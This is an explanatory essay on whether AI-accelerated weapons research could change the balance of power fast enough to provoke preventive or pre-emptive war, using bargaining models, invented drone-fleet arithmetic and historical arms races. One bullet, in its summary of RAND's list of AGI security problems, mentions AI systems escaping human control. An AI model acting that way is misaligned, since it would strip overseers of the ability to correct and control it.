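# How AI-accelerated military research could shift the balance of power fast enough to look like an existential threat

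## What has to be judged, and the terms for judging it

AI-accelerated military research means using artificial intelligence to do weapons-development work that scientists and engineers now do, such as proposing designs, running simulations and writing control software. The pace of weapons development already varies widely. Work on the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry part of the US nuclear arsenal, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how the war in Ukraine has cut development cycles for AI-enabled weapons from years to months. If AI brought wartime speed to much more of military technology, a weaker state might overtake a stronger one within a few years, and the stronger state's government might foresee this.

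Someone assessing a particular AI programme therefore faces this question: could it change the balance of power so fast that a rival fears for its survival? The balance of power means how the military strength of rival states compares, and so what each could take or defend by force. The path from a research programme to a war has six links:

1. AI shortens the time it takes to design and test new weapons.
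2. Factories turn the designs into large forces, and do so faster than the rival's factories can.
3. Those forces can win battles that the state would previously have lost.
4. The advantage extends to the rival's nuclear weapons, so that its threat to retaliate no longer protects it.
5. The rival's leaders come to believe that their state or regime may not survive.
6. They act on that belief, through sabotage, a conventional attack or the use of nuclear weapons.

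The chain can break at any step. A military may have excellent technology and fail to absorb it. In *AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig compares this to setting a feast before someone whose jaw is wired shut. A new drone may turn out to be easy to jam. And a state that could win every conventional battle may still not dare to invade a country whose nuclear weapons could destroy several of its cities. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence does break the chain, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

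Belief and action can occur even if every earlier link fails, because leaders act on what they think a rival's programme will do. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, holds that the actual rate of AI progress matters less for stability than decision-makers' beliefs and expectations about it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst gives each of the first four links an even chance, provided the one before it holds. The chance that all four hold, making the threat real, is one in sixteen, or about 6%. The chance of an attack could be higher, because the rival's leaders will make their own estimate, probably from worse information, and might attack over a programme that was about to stall in production.

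They might also miss a real threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss the most advanced AI as science fiction, which would make an attack to stop it less likely. It is unclear how long policymakers would keep dismissing it once progress was visible.

### Where the worry comes from

Much of the literature concerns AI far more capable than a tool for designing drones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Neither is strictly necessary to start the chain, since a narrower system could do so by speeding up one important kind of weapons research. But more capable AI could speed up more fields of research at once, and the largest claims depend on superintelligence.

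The central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition as a level of advantage "sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a version suited to states, in which the holder can get the outcomes it wants across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely.

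A decisive strategic advantage is a very high bar, and Patell and Guest doubt that AI would meet it. A government can fear for its survival merely because one rival will soon be able to defeat it, even if that rival could never dominate the world and would lose its lead within five years. An analyst who shows that a programme falls short of a decisive strategic advantage has therefore ruled out the worst case, but not the smaller advantages that could still make a government fear for its survival.

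In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest claim, that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, 2025). He reasoned that a huge workforce of automated researchers could get through decades of weapons development in a few years. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence might therefore be worth as much as the 20 to 30 years of technology that separated the US-led coalition from Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He also thought this lead would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

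The comparison shows that a technological lead can be decisive in battle, but it is weaker evidence for the other steps in the argument. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained its crews, so the example doesn't show whether research and production can be fast. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the example provides no test of the claim about deterrence.

Pruet and colleagues use an example that makes the worry about research speed easier to check. In their example, by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field has advanced as far as it once would have in a century. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines has not yet made its first deployment, but the science of finding submarines is already fifty years past the level once expected for the end of its service life. The tenfold figure is an assumption. They report that there are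 very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it forward, and the experts they interviewed did not claim to know either. The arithmetic does show that, because governments plan strategic weapons over decades, a large enough speed-up would overtake those plans before anyone could revise them.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a US research organisation, set out a broader list in February 2025. It contains five problems that AGI might pose for national security, which Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented to a US Senate subcommittee the following month:

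- "Wonder weapons" might appear suddenly and give a decisive advantage to whoever has them first. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in cyberspace.
- A systemic shift might alter the global balance of power, for instance by favouring large numbers of weapons over precise ones, or those who search over those who hide.
- People without expertise might get enough help to develop weapons of mass destruction.
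- AI systems might act with enough independence to escape human control.
- The race to build AGI might itself cause instability, because governments respond to what they think a rival can do.

A drone build-up looks more like a systemic shift than a wonder weapon. It takes factories, stockpiles and training, and Mitre notes that in past military innovation the ability to adopt a technology mattered more than inventing it first. A rival has some chance of seeing the build-up as it happens, which would give it time to respond in kind and to consider attacking.

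Fearon regards wonder weapons and a systemic shift as too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or an attack. A state that can destroy some of an invader's cities remains dangerous to invade, even for an army with swarms of highly capable drones, and it has many ways to protect that ability. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI would make it safe to conquer a nuclear power. It is a weaker reason to expect that nobody will start a war, because the threatened government would have to be convinced by it too. Patell and Guest note that experts' estimates of the likelihood of an attack to stop a rival's AI vary dramatically, with Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

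### Two invented states

A simple example helps test each link. The rising state, whose military power is growing quickly, has 100,000 usable attack drones, meaning drones that are built, armed and ready to launch. The threatened state, which expects the rising state to overtake it, has 1 million. Both states have nuclear weapons. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and neither state represents a real country.

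"Rising" describes the direction of change. The rising state in the example starts out weaker, but a leading power that was pulling further ahead would also be rising. Much of the literature concerns that case, with the United States reaching advanced AI before China.

The rising state needs ten times as many drones to draw level, if its rival builds none. How soon it gets there depends on its doubling time, the time a stock such as a drone fleet or a robot workforce takes to double. After two years, the fleet reaches 400,000 if it doubles every year, and 1.6 million if it doubles every six months. A modest error in estimating the doubling time can therefore change whether the threatened state appears to have a comfortable lead or to have already lost it.

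The outcome of a battle depends on coordination and cost as well as numbers. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another and do not each need a human pilot. A state that can fly swarms may get far more out of 100,000 drones than one that needs a pilot for each. The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. If stopping a $1,000 drone takes a $3,000 interceptor, the defender spends three dollars for every one the attacker spends, and stopping a million such drones would cost it $3 billion.

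A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces could survive an attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, puts next-generation drones among the weapons that could give sweeping advantages while leaving a rival's nuclear deterrent intact. In its account, only a "strategic monopoly", in which one state escapes the threat of nuclear retaliation, would leave that state's rivals at its mercy. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, likewise argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

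So the rising state could build 10 million drones and still have good reason not to march on its neighbour's capital. The neighbour's leaders might be alarmed by the drones anyway.

### Threats, fears and two kinds of attack

Much writing about AI uses "existential threat" to mean a threat to humanity as a whole. Patell and Guest use it to mean a threat to the survival of a particular country, which is the sense that matters for the threatened state. A state can cease to exist, or a regime can fall, while nearly all of its people survive. Rendall and colleagues separate three dangers of an AI race: a country's rival may overtake it, the race may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. Losing control of AI could endanger everyone, but a government can start a war over the balance of power without considering that danger.

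A perceived existential threat is a government's belief, right or wrong, that its state or regime may not survive what a rival will soon be able to do. According to Patell and Guest, before a rival saw the United States this way, it would have to believe that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to gain one, and that the United States would want to use it to destroy other states. Doubt about any of these weakens the case for attacking. Evidence about them is hard to get, partly because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles.

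A state makes a preventive attack because it expects to be much weaker later, and a pre-emptive attack because the other side seems about to attack. Suppose the rising state has reached 300,000 drones and shows no sign of planning a war. If the threatened state bombs the rising state's drone factories to stop the growth, the attack is preventive. If satellites instead show the rising state loading its drones onto launchers near the border, and the threatened state fires first, the attack is pre-emptive.

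Published work often blurs pre-emptive and preventive attacks. Pruet and colleagues, for example, write of a "preemptive attack" by a state that wants to avoid a worse position in the future, which is preventive on the stricter usage. The difference matters because a state pre-empts when it sees signs that an attack is imminent, and its rival might remove those signs by pulling the launchers back from the border. A preventive attack depends instead on a forecast about the years ahead, so a rising state can provoke one even if its plans are entirely peaceful. It can also fall short of open war, since Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the possible means.

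A rising state cannot bind itself today not to use its greater power tomorrow, which is known as the commitment problem. Its neighbour therefore has grounds to doubt a promise that it will never use its new drones against them, even if the rising state means it. Patell and Guest give two reasons for this doubt. The penalties that deter the state from breaking its promise now may look trivial once it is far stronger, and the people in charge, or their aims, may change.

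The threatened state must therefore compare the war it could fight now with the position it expects to be in later, and the speed of the shift affects that comparison. Pruet and colleagues contrast two cases. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the state that is behind in AI would be worse off if it attacked, and it could tolerate the result of waiting. If AI brings a decisive advantage abruptly, waiting might leave that state worse off than a war would, which gives it stronger reasons to attack.

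## How large and fast a shift makes attacking first look rational

War is expensive, so two governments that agree on who would probably win can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose the two invented states dispute territory worth 100. The threatened state has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 20. Fighting would leave the threatened state with 40 on average (60 minus 20) and the rising state with 20 (40 minus 20). Any division that gives the threatened state between 40 and 80 would leave both better off than war.

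*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the commitment problem as one reason rational governments sometimes fight. Suppose a threatened state's chance of winning a war will soon drop to 20%, and fighting would do it damage worth 20% of the disputed territory. It will then expect to gain nothing from a war, so the rising state will be able to demand all the territory. Both states would gain if the rising state could bind itself to keep conceding a fair share in later years, but the most it can credibly offer is the whole territory for now. If the later losses outweigh that offer, the threatened state does better to fight while it still has the advantage.

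In Fearon's model, the threatened state may attack first even though both governments know the odds, understand each other's aims and would like to avoid the costs of war. It fears "the peace it will have to accept" from a stronger rival, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

The political scientist Robert Powell generalized this in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus within a single period. The surplus is what remains after each side has received what it could get by fighting. It can compensate the declining state for a small shift but not for a large one.

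### A test with four cases

The test below is an illustration based on these published models. It simplifies Fearon's version and adds the possibility that submitting to a rival is worse than losing the disputed territory. The values are averages per period, on a scale where 1 means holding everything in dispute and 0 means holding none of it.

Attacking now is worth **p − c**, where p is the threatened state's chance of winning now and c is the cost of war.

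Waiting is worth **(1 − d) + d × V**, where d is the weight on the future. V is either q − c or the worst terms the rival would impose, whichever is larger, and q is the chance of winning later.

The first part of the waiting formula, 1 − d, is what the threatened state gets in the present period if the rising state concedes everything, the most it can do to keep the peace. V is the larger of the two numbers because the threatened state can always fight later if the terms on offer are worse than a war. With d at 0.9, the present period counts for 10% of the total and everything afterwards for 90%. A government that discounts the future by about 5% a year would set d at 0.9 for a two-year period.

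Suppose the threatened state now has a 60% chance of winning a war. If the rising state's drone fleet doubled every year, that chance would fall to 55% after two years. If the fleet doubled every six months, it would reach 1.6 million drones in the same period, and the chance would fall to 20%.

| Case | Chance of winning later (q) | Cost of war (c) | Worst terms | Attack now | Wait | Better choice |
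|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow shift | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.415 | Wait |
| 2. Fast shift | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Attack |
| 3. Fast shift, very costly war | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Wait |
| 4. As case 3, but subjugation expected | 0.2 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.35 | Attack |

In case 1, the threatened state can wait because it will still have a good chance of winning a war two years from now. In case 2, if it waits, it gets everything for two years and nothing afterwards, so even a destructive war now is better.

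Case 3 has the same drone build-up, but the cost of war is 0.7, which is high enough to deter an attack. A government could arrive at roughly that figure without expecting catastrophe. If a limited war costs 0.2, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it becomes a nuclear war costing 5, the average cost is 0.68. The result depends heavily on the one-in-ten estimate. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might expect to contain a limited attack on AI facilities. A government that was sure of this would put the cost back near 0.2, as in case 2.

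Only the feared terms change in case 4. A value of −1 means the state loses everything in dispute plus something equally valuable, such as its independence. The threatened state would rather fight a nearly hopeless war later (−0.5) than submit (−1), but fighting now (−0.1) is better than either. Attacking becomes the better choice once the terms fall below about −0.22. With terms of −1, a cost of war above 1.4 would still deter an attack. A government certain that an attack would bring a nuclear war with a cost of 5 would therefore wait, even if it expected subjugation.

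An analyst therefore needs to estimate both the speed of the shift and what the rival thinks would follow it. Faced with the same build-up, a government that expects hard bargaining may wait, while one that expects to lose its country may attack.

### How fast is too fast

With a war cost of 0.2 and worst terms of 0, the threatened state does better by attacking if its chance of winning will fall from 60% to below about 53% within one period. Such a small drop is enough because Fearon assumes that the rising state sets the terms and so keeps everything both sides save by avoiding war.

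In Powell's version of the model, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings from avoiding war. If the threatened state could do that here, and the rising state would also lose 0.2 from a war, the threatened state's chance of winning would have to fall below about 13% before attacking first became rational. The threshold therefore depends heavily on which side would have more bargaining power, which is hard to know in advance.

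Powell also considers a war that destroys a fixed share of whatever is in dispute. If it destroys a fifth, the chance of winning has to shift by at least 25 percentage points before attacking is rational. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough. But in his model the worst outcome for a state is ending up with nothing, so these thresholds do not apply to a government that fears something worse, as in case 4.

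The speed of a shift matters separately from its total size. Suppose the threatened state's chance of winning a war falls from 60% to 20% in eight steps of five points, over 16 years. The state ends up as weak as in case 2, but it is not better off attacking at any step.

This result requires the rising state to make very large concessions. In case 1, it has to give up at least 85% of what is in dispute during the first two years. If it offers only half, waiting is worth 0.365 to the threatened state, which should then attack even though the shift is slow.

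A fleet that keeps doubling doesn't reduce the threatened state's chance of winning in even steps, either. The fleet that doubles every year also reaches 1.6 million, but after four years. If the threatened state waits in case 1, two years later its chance of winning will be about to fall from 55% to 20%. Attacking will then be worth 0.35 and waiting 0.1. Waiting was right at first only because the state could still fight later. In this example the dangerous moment comes shortly before the rising state overtakes its rival, so an analyst has to repeat the test as the fleet grows.

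Fearon's simplest model also has a single, permanent shift in power. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might expect an AI-based advantage to be temporary, because the rival would catch up or gain some other advantage. In case 2, waiting becomes the better choice if the threatened state expects to regain its old position within about three and a half years of being overtaken. It would also have to be able to recover what it had conceded, which it couldn't do if it had been conquered in the meantime.

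Powell describes a separate route to war, in which a state finds that paying indefinitely for enough forces to deter its rival would cost more than fighting a war to remove the threat. If the threatened state matched every new drone with one of its own, it might avoid being overtaken and still come to see war as cheaper.

### Programmes that the rival cannot see

A government that expects to be attacked for starting an arms programme may decide against it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) includes this choice in a model of preventive war. If the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of attack deters it and peace holds. But a state that can hide the investment may be tempted to present its rival with a finished force. Because the rival knows this, it may strike without conclusive evidence of a programme, and could hit a state that has none.

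With the numbers from case 2, even a modest suspicion can make attacking first look rational. For the threatened state, waiting is worth 0.1 if the rising state has a hidden programme, and 0.46 if it has none and the balance stays as it is. Attacking is worth 0.4 either way. Attacking therefore has the higher expected value once the threatened state puts the chance of a hidden programme above one in six, or about 17%. If governments judged that chance correctly and attacked right at the threshold, five in six of the attacks would be against states with no hidden programme.

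Uncertainty about future power can also help keep the peace. *Peaceful Uncertainty* (Bas and Schub, 2017) drops the usual assumption that governments know how power will shift. In its model, states estimate future power from past and present capabilities and keep updating the estimate. Shifting power still causes war, but models that assume perfect foresight predict too much war.

The two findings are compatible. Doubt makes waiting less attractive than it would be if the rising state clearly had no programme, but more attractive than if an overwhelming force were certain to arrive. A government that isn't sure AI will speed up weapons research at all has a reason to wait that the governments in Fearon's model lack, though that reason weakens as the evidence of a speed-up improves.

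### Fear of a surprise attack

So far the threatened state has had years to decide, but it can have only hours if striking first brings a large advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it.

In his model, no peaceful division holds once the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. If whichever state strikes first wins 75% of the time, each state's chance of winning is 50 points higher if it attacks than if it waits to be attacked. If war costs each side 20% of the value at stake, the combined cost is 40%, which is less than the gain from striking first, so no peaceful division is stable. Powell shows that the same mechanism drives preventive war. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the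 chance to strike first, which is itself a large, rapid shift in power.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war on their own. He thinks they more plausibly narrow the range of workable settlements and so aggravate other causes of war. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently had extreme views about the value of striking first, he finds no sign that they thought this made war unavoidable, since they had been living at peace with the same military technology. That argument would be weaker for a new kind of drone that could suddenly destroy a rival's fleet on the ground, because the two states would have no record of living peacefully with it.

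Fear may also feed on itself, as one side fears an attack, the other fears what that fear may lead to, and so on. In a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether two rational players could fall victim to this logic. His example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is a householder who meets a burglar, where either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

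According to Schelling (1980), a later edition of the book, fear of the other side's fear mostly doesn't make attacking first rational, provided that both sides calculate and both know the basic odds. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace. If each side sees a 20% chance that the other will attack irrationally, both still prefer to hold back, and each knows that the other does. If the chance is 80%, both attack at once. The further layers of fear make no difference in either case.

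Schelling finds that fear can compound when people or systems react without a firm decision rule:

- A nervous person becomes more likely to shoot as the other person grows more nervous.
- In a group that decides by vote, more members may favour attacking as the danger seems to rise.
- Operators of a warning system who worry more about missing an attack will accept weaker evidence of one. They are then more likely to mistake a seagull for a plane and launch by accident, which gives the other side good reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

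The warning-system problem could make even a fairly small shift in the balance of power dangerous. Both governments might rightly conclude that a deliberate attack makes no sense and still raise the risk of an accidental one.

### How well the test fits real governments

The four-case test treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows how a divided country can fight a war that it would avoid if it acted as one. Suppose a ruling faction takes 90% of its country's resources while it holds power and 10% if it loses power. It has a 40% chance of staying in power in peacetime and a 90% chance after a victorious war. The country has a 60% chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources in dispute. Each country as a whole would prefer peace if the faction's country received between 48% and 68% of those resources. But the faction would need about 94% to prefer peace,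 far more than the other country would concede to avoid a war. An insecure government may therefore attack when, by the four-case test, its country should wait.

The test also rests on the assumption that a war settles the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise theories of this kind for failing to explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. A defeated state may survive, rebuild its factories and start rising again. If victory in case 2 gave the threatened state everything in dispute only until its rival recovered, the war would be worth fighting only if the recovery took at least about 13 years. That condition could be hard to meet when attacking a programme whose main assets were software and know-how, because these might survive the loss of a data centre.

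Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested this logic with students in Nanjing. In each round a rising player offered a declining player a share of ten tokens, which the declining player could accept or fight over. If the declining player accepted, the pair bargained over ten more tokens, but by then the declining player's chance of winning a fight had dropped from 80% to 30%. A fight was for all 20 tokens and cost each player five. Fighting at once was worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player, one more than the rising player could offer in the first stage. In theory the declining players should always have fought at once, but they did so 56.6% of the time.

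When the researchers lowered the initial chance of winning to 70%, fighting was worth only nine tokens and the theory predicted peace, but players still fought 41.0% of the time. Changing the cost of fighting had a larger effect. With the original odds, players fought at once in 71.8% of rounds when fighting cost one token and in 26.8% when it cost nine. Letting them exchange non-binding messages beforehand cut that share from 56.6% to 28.9%.

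Students playing for about ten dollars are a poor guide to how often governments would start a war, but larger shifts and cheaper wars did make them fight more often, as the theory predicts. Their behaviour didn't change abruptly at the calculated threshold, which suggests treating a test result of 0.4 against 0.415 as a close call and 0.4 against 0.1 as a clear warning.

The theory is hard to test on real wars because it concerns what leaders expected, and most data record only the power that states actually had. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast power and used its forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it. This supports the theory's claim that such shifts raise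 the risk of war, but the risk may still be low, and the forecasts may differ from what leaders believed at the time.

Scholars disagree about how much the preventive motive explains. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy agrees that "better now than later" logic has played a part in many decisions to go to war, but can think of no case in which it was enough on its own. If Levy is right, a fast AI-driven build-up is most dangerous between states that already have another reason to fight.

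## How quickly past weapons changed the balance, and how long the lead lasted

In the fast-shift case above, attacking made sense because the threatened state's chance of winning was about to fall by 40 percentage points within two years. The dates of past leaps in military technology give a rough check on whether a shift that fast is plausible.

In the table below, the decision is when a government committed to building or buying the weapon. Proof is when the advantage became hard for other governments to doubt, usually because of a war or a test. The match is when a rival first had a comparable weapon or an effective counter, often well before it had as many weapons.

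| Weapon | Decision | First use in numbers | Proof | Rival's match or counter | Decision to proof | Proof to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussian breech-loading rifle | 1840 | 45,000 built by 1848 | War with Austria, 1866 | French Chassepot rifle, adopted in 1866 and in general use by 1870 | 26 years | Up to 4 years |
| HMS *Dreadnought* | Early 1905 | Eight ships by October 1909 | Sea trials, October 1906 | First German dreadnought, October 1909 | Under 2 years | 3 years |
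| Atomic bomb | 1942 | Two dropped in 1945; about 50 in stock in 1948 | August 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 | 3 years | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | January 1950 | Usable bombs from 1954 | Test, November 1952 | Soviet test, November 1955 | Just under 3 years | 3 years |
| Precision weapons | About 1965 | Vietnam, 1972 | Gulf War, 1991 | Russian cruise-missile strikes in Syria, 2015 | About 26 years | More than 20 years |
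| Azerbaijan's drones | 2012 (Israeli), 2020 (Turkish) | 2020 | Nagorno-Karabakh war, autumn 2020 | None by September 2023 | 8 years, or a few months for the Turkish drones | At least 3 years |

Once an advantage was clear, rivals usually took three or four years to produce a first response. The time needed to build the advantage varied far more.

### Old advantages that a war exposed

In 1866, a Prussian soldier could fire about six shots a minute because his Dreyse "needle gun" loaded from the rear of the barrel, while an Austrian with a muzzle-loader could fire one or two. Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks, to general surprise. In June, a London newspaper had called it quite possible that Austrian troops would be occupying Berlin within a month, as Bennett (2022) recounts in *International analysis of battlefield performance in the Austro-Prussian War, 1866–1870*.

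Prussia had ordered 60,000 of the rifles in 1840, but its factories were slow, and in the 1850s most of its infantry still carried muskets. The British army had tested the rifle around 1850 and rejected it as too complicated and delicate. Other armies therefore had years to copy the rifle, but they misjudged what it could do.

They misjudged it partly because the rifle was much more effective when combined with Prussian tactics. Prussian infantry moved in small, flexible columns and spread out before contact, while the Austrians charged in large columns into rapid fire. According to Bennett, much of the British press first credited the victory to the rifle and only later gave weight to Prussian discipline and speed of movement. *The Prusso-German RMA, 1840–1871* describes the new technology as a catalyst for changes in tactics, organisation and state policy that began in the 1840s, a generation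 before the rest of Europe saw the results in one summer.

The lead in rifles then disappeared quickly. Within days of the decisive battle, every army in Europe was rushing to buy breech-loaders, according to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare. By 1870 French infantry had the Chassepot, a rifle with at least twice the needle gun's range. Prussia and its German allies beat France anyway, helped by much-improved artillery, which suggests that a rival that matches the best-known weapon may still be behind in other military capabilities.

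Precision weapons followed a similar course. The United States began developing laser-guided bombs in about 1965 and dropped thousands of them over Vietnam. In May 1972 they brought down the Thanh Hoa bridge, which had survived years of attacks with unguided bombs, but that success didn't win the war. Over the next two decades the US military added stealth aircraft, satellite navigation, better sensors and new training.

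The US-led coalition used this combination against Iraq's army in 1991. Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* reports 292 coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead, with 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. The United States took about 26 years to get from its first laser-guided bombs to that result, almost exactly as long as Prussia took with its rifle.

The end of the American lead is harder to date. Soviet forces had their own laser-guided weapons in the 1980s, but they lacked much of the surrounding system. The table uses 2015, when Russia first fired modern long-range cruise missiles in war, but a date several years earlier or later would also be defensible.

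A long-prepared advantage can shock a rival, but it gives the rival little chance to attack preventively, because the balance has already shifted by the time a war reveals it. Austria could have fought Prussia on better terms in the 1850s if its generals had understood what the rifle would do. Governments watching from outside the war still have time to respond, and China reorganised its forces for high-technology war after the 1991 Gulf War. An AI programme would be more likely to provoke a preventive attack if a rival could see the advantage coming before it was complete.

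### Build-ups that really were fast

HMS *Dreadnought* was a British battleship with ten 12-inch guns and steam turbines that made it faster than any battleship then afloat. Admiral John Fisher's committee settled the main features in early 1905, workers laid the keel that October, and the ship was undergoing sea trials a year later. Japan had started a similar ship five months before *Dreadnought*'s keel was laid, but ran short of guns. The first American equivalents were not complete until early 1910, according to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS*. Britain led because it built faster, helped by a simplified hull and a limited range of standard steel plates.

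*Dreadnought* also devalued Britain's own fleet of older battleships, the largest in the world. Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, argues that this eliminated Britain's advantage and gave Germany an opportunity. Skold (2023), in *The Race with No Finish Line*, disagrees, arguing that Britain had a temporary technical edge and a lasting financial one, since its yards could build comparable ships for less. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, had to suspend construction and switch to ships that would cost twice as much as his old ones, and he nearly resigned.

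Skold puts German building time at 42 months, or 35 when rushed, compared with 12 months for *Dreadnought*. Those figures may exaggerate the gap, since the first German dreadnought, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, about 26 months after work on its hull began. By then Britain had five dreadnoughts and three of the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers, according to Weapons and Warfare.

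Germany raised its building rate to three large ships a year in 1906 and four in 1908. British intelligence then suggested that by 1914 Britain might have only 16 dreadnoughts to Germany's 13. But Britain entered the First World War with 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany with 26 (Bönker, 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). The outcome supports Skold's view, although Germany did not fall far short of its target of two capital ships for every three British ones, ending up with about 1.7.

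Sandhaus's point could still matter for drones. If a new kind of swarm made all earlier drones nearly useless, including the threatened state's million, the rising state would no longer need to build ten times its present fleet to catch up. It would only need to build the new type faster than the threatened state. Britain stayed ahead after 1906 because it had more money and better shipyards, so in such a case an analyst would need to compare the two states' factories.

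For the nuclear weapons in the table, the length of the lead depends heavily on whether it ends when the rival tests its first bomb or when the rival matches the leader's arsenal. With more than 100,000 workers and wartime priority, the United States went from deciding to build an atomic bomb to using two in about three years. It then had a monopoly for four years, during which some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union. But it had only 13 bombs in 1947, and 170 by 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. The Soviet Union did not match the size of the American arsenal until long after that test.

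The United States exploded a two-stage hydrogen device three years before the Soviet Union did, but its lead in usable designs was about 20 months. President Truman ordered work on the weapon in January 1950. The device exploded in November 1952 was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it weighed around 80 tons and depended on refrigerated liquid fuel, so it was no use as a weapon. A design that a bomber could carry followed in March 1954. The Soviet Union dropped a comparable two-stage bomb from an aircraft in November 1955.

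Azerbaijan's 2020 victory over Armenian forces followed both long preparation and a fast build-up. Azerbaijan had been buying Israeli drones for years, including in a reported $1.6 billion arms deal in 2012, and added Turkish armed drones only months before the war. In 44 days its forces retook much of the territory lost in the 1990s. Drones destroyed tanks, artillery and air defences, and Azerbaijan flew old biplanes as bait so that Armenian crews would reveal their positions.

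The case suggests that a state can skip most of the research and production stages if someone will sell it the finished weapon. It is weaker evidence of how drones would perform against a strong opponent. Azerbaijan also had more money, effective ground troops and Turkish help, and much of Armenia's air defence equipment dated from Soviet times. In Ukraine in 2022, Russian air defences made the same Turkish drones far less useful within months.

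### What slows a rival's reply

*The Diffusion of Military Power*, by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, offers a general explanation of why some innovations spread quickly. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the book, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. An expensive weapon that suits how forces already fight, such as a better battleship, favours rich states, while a cheap one that demands a new way of fighting can favour a newcomer with fewer habits to unlearn. Attack drones look closer to the cheap kind, which is mildly encouraging for a weaker state trying to overtake a stronger one.

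Horowitz's theory applies once states have "the necessary exposure to an innovation" (quoted in a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly). European armies got that exposure in 1866, when they saw Prussia win a war with the needle gun. If a state developed new weapons largely inside data centres, its rivals might get that exposure much later, which would delay their response.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become harder to copy over the past 150 years because their complexity has risen exponentially. A state that steals the plans for a modern fighter still lacks the experience needed to make thousands of demanding parts work together. The paper compares Germany's quick answer to *Dreadnought* with China's long effort to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about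 12 years after the F-22. In a follow-up article in The Diplomat, Gilli and Gilli argued that China still lagged in jet engines and aerospace software. They noted that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

The political scientist Robert Farley objected that comparing *Dreadnought* with stealth aircraft was unfair, because the battleship mostly recombined existing technology while stealth required new research. Gilli and Gilli replied that several of the battleship's components were new or still in development, and that it was the most complex weapon of its day (*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, The Diplomat, 2019). They added that the F-22 itself refined earlier stealth aircraft and engines. Their reply is reasonable, but two cases a century apart are weak evidence of a general trend. Farley also pointed out that export controls and intellectual-property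 law hold back imitators (*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, The Diplomat, 2019). Some of China's delay may therefore reflect legal barriers as well as complexity.

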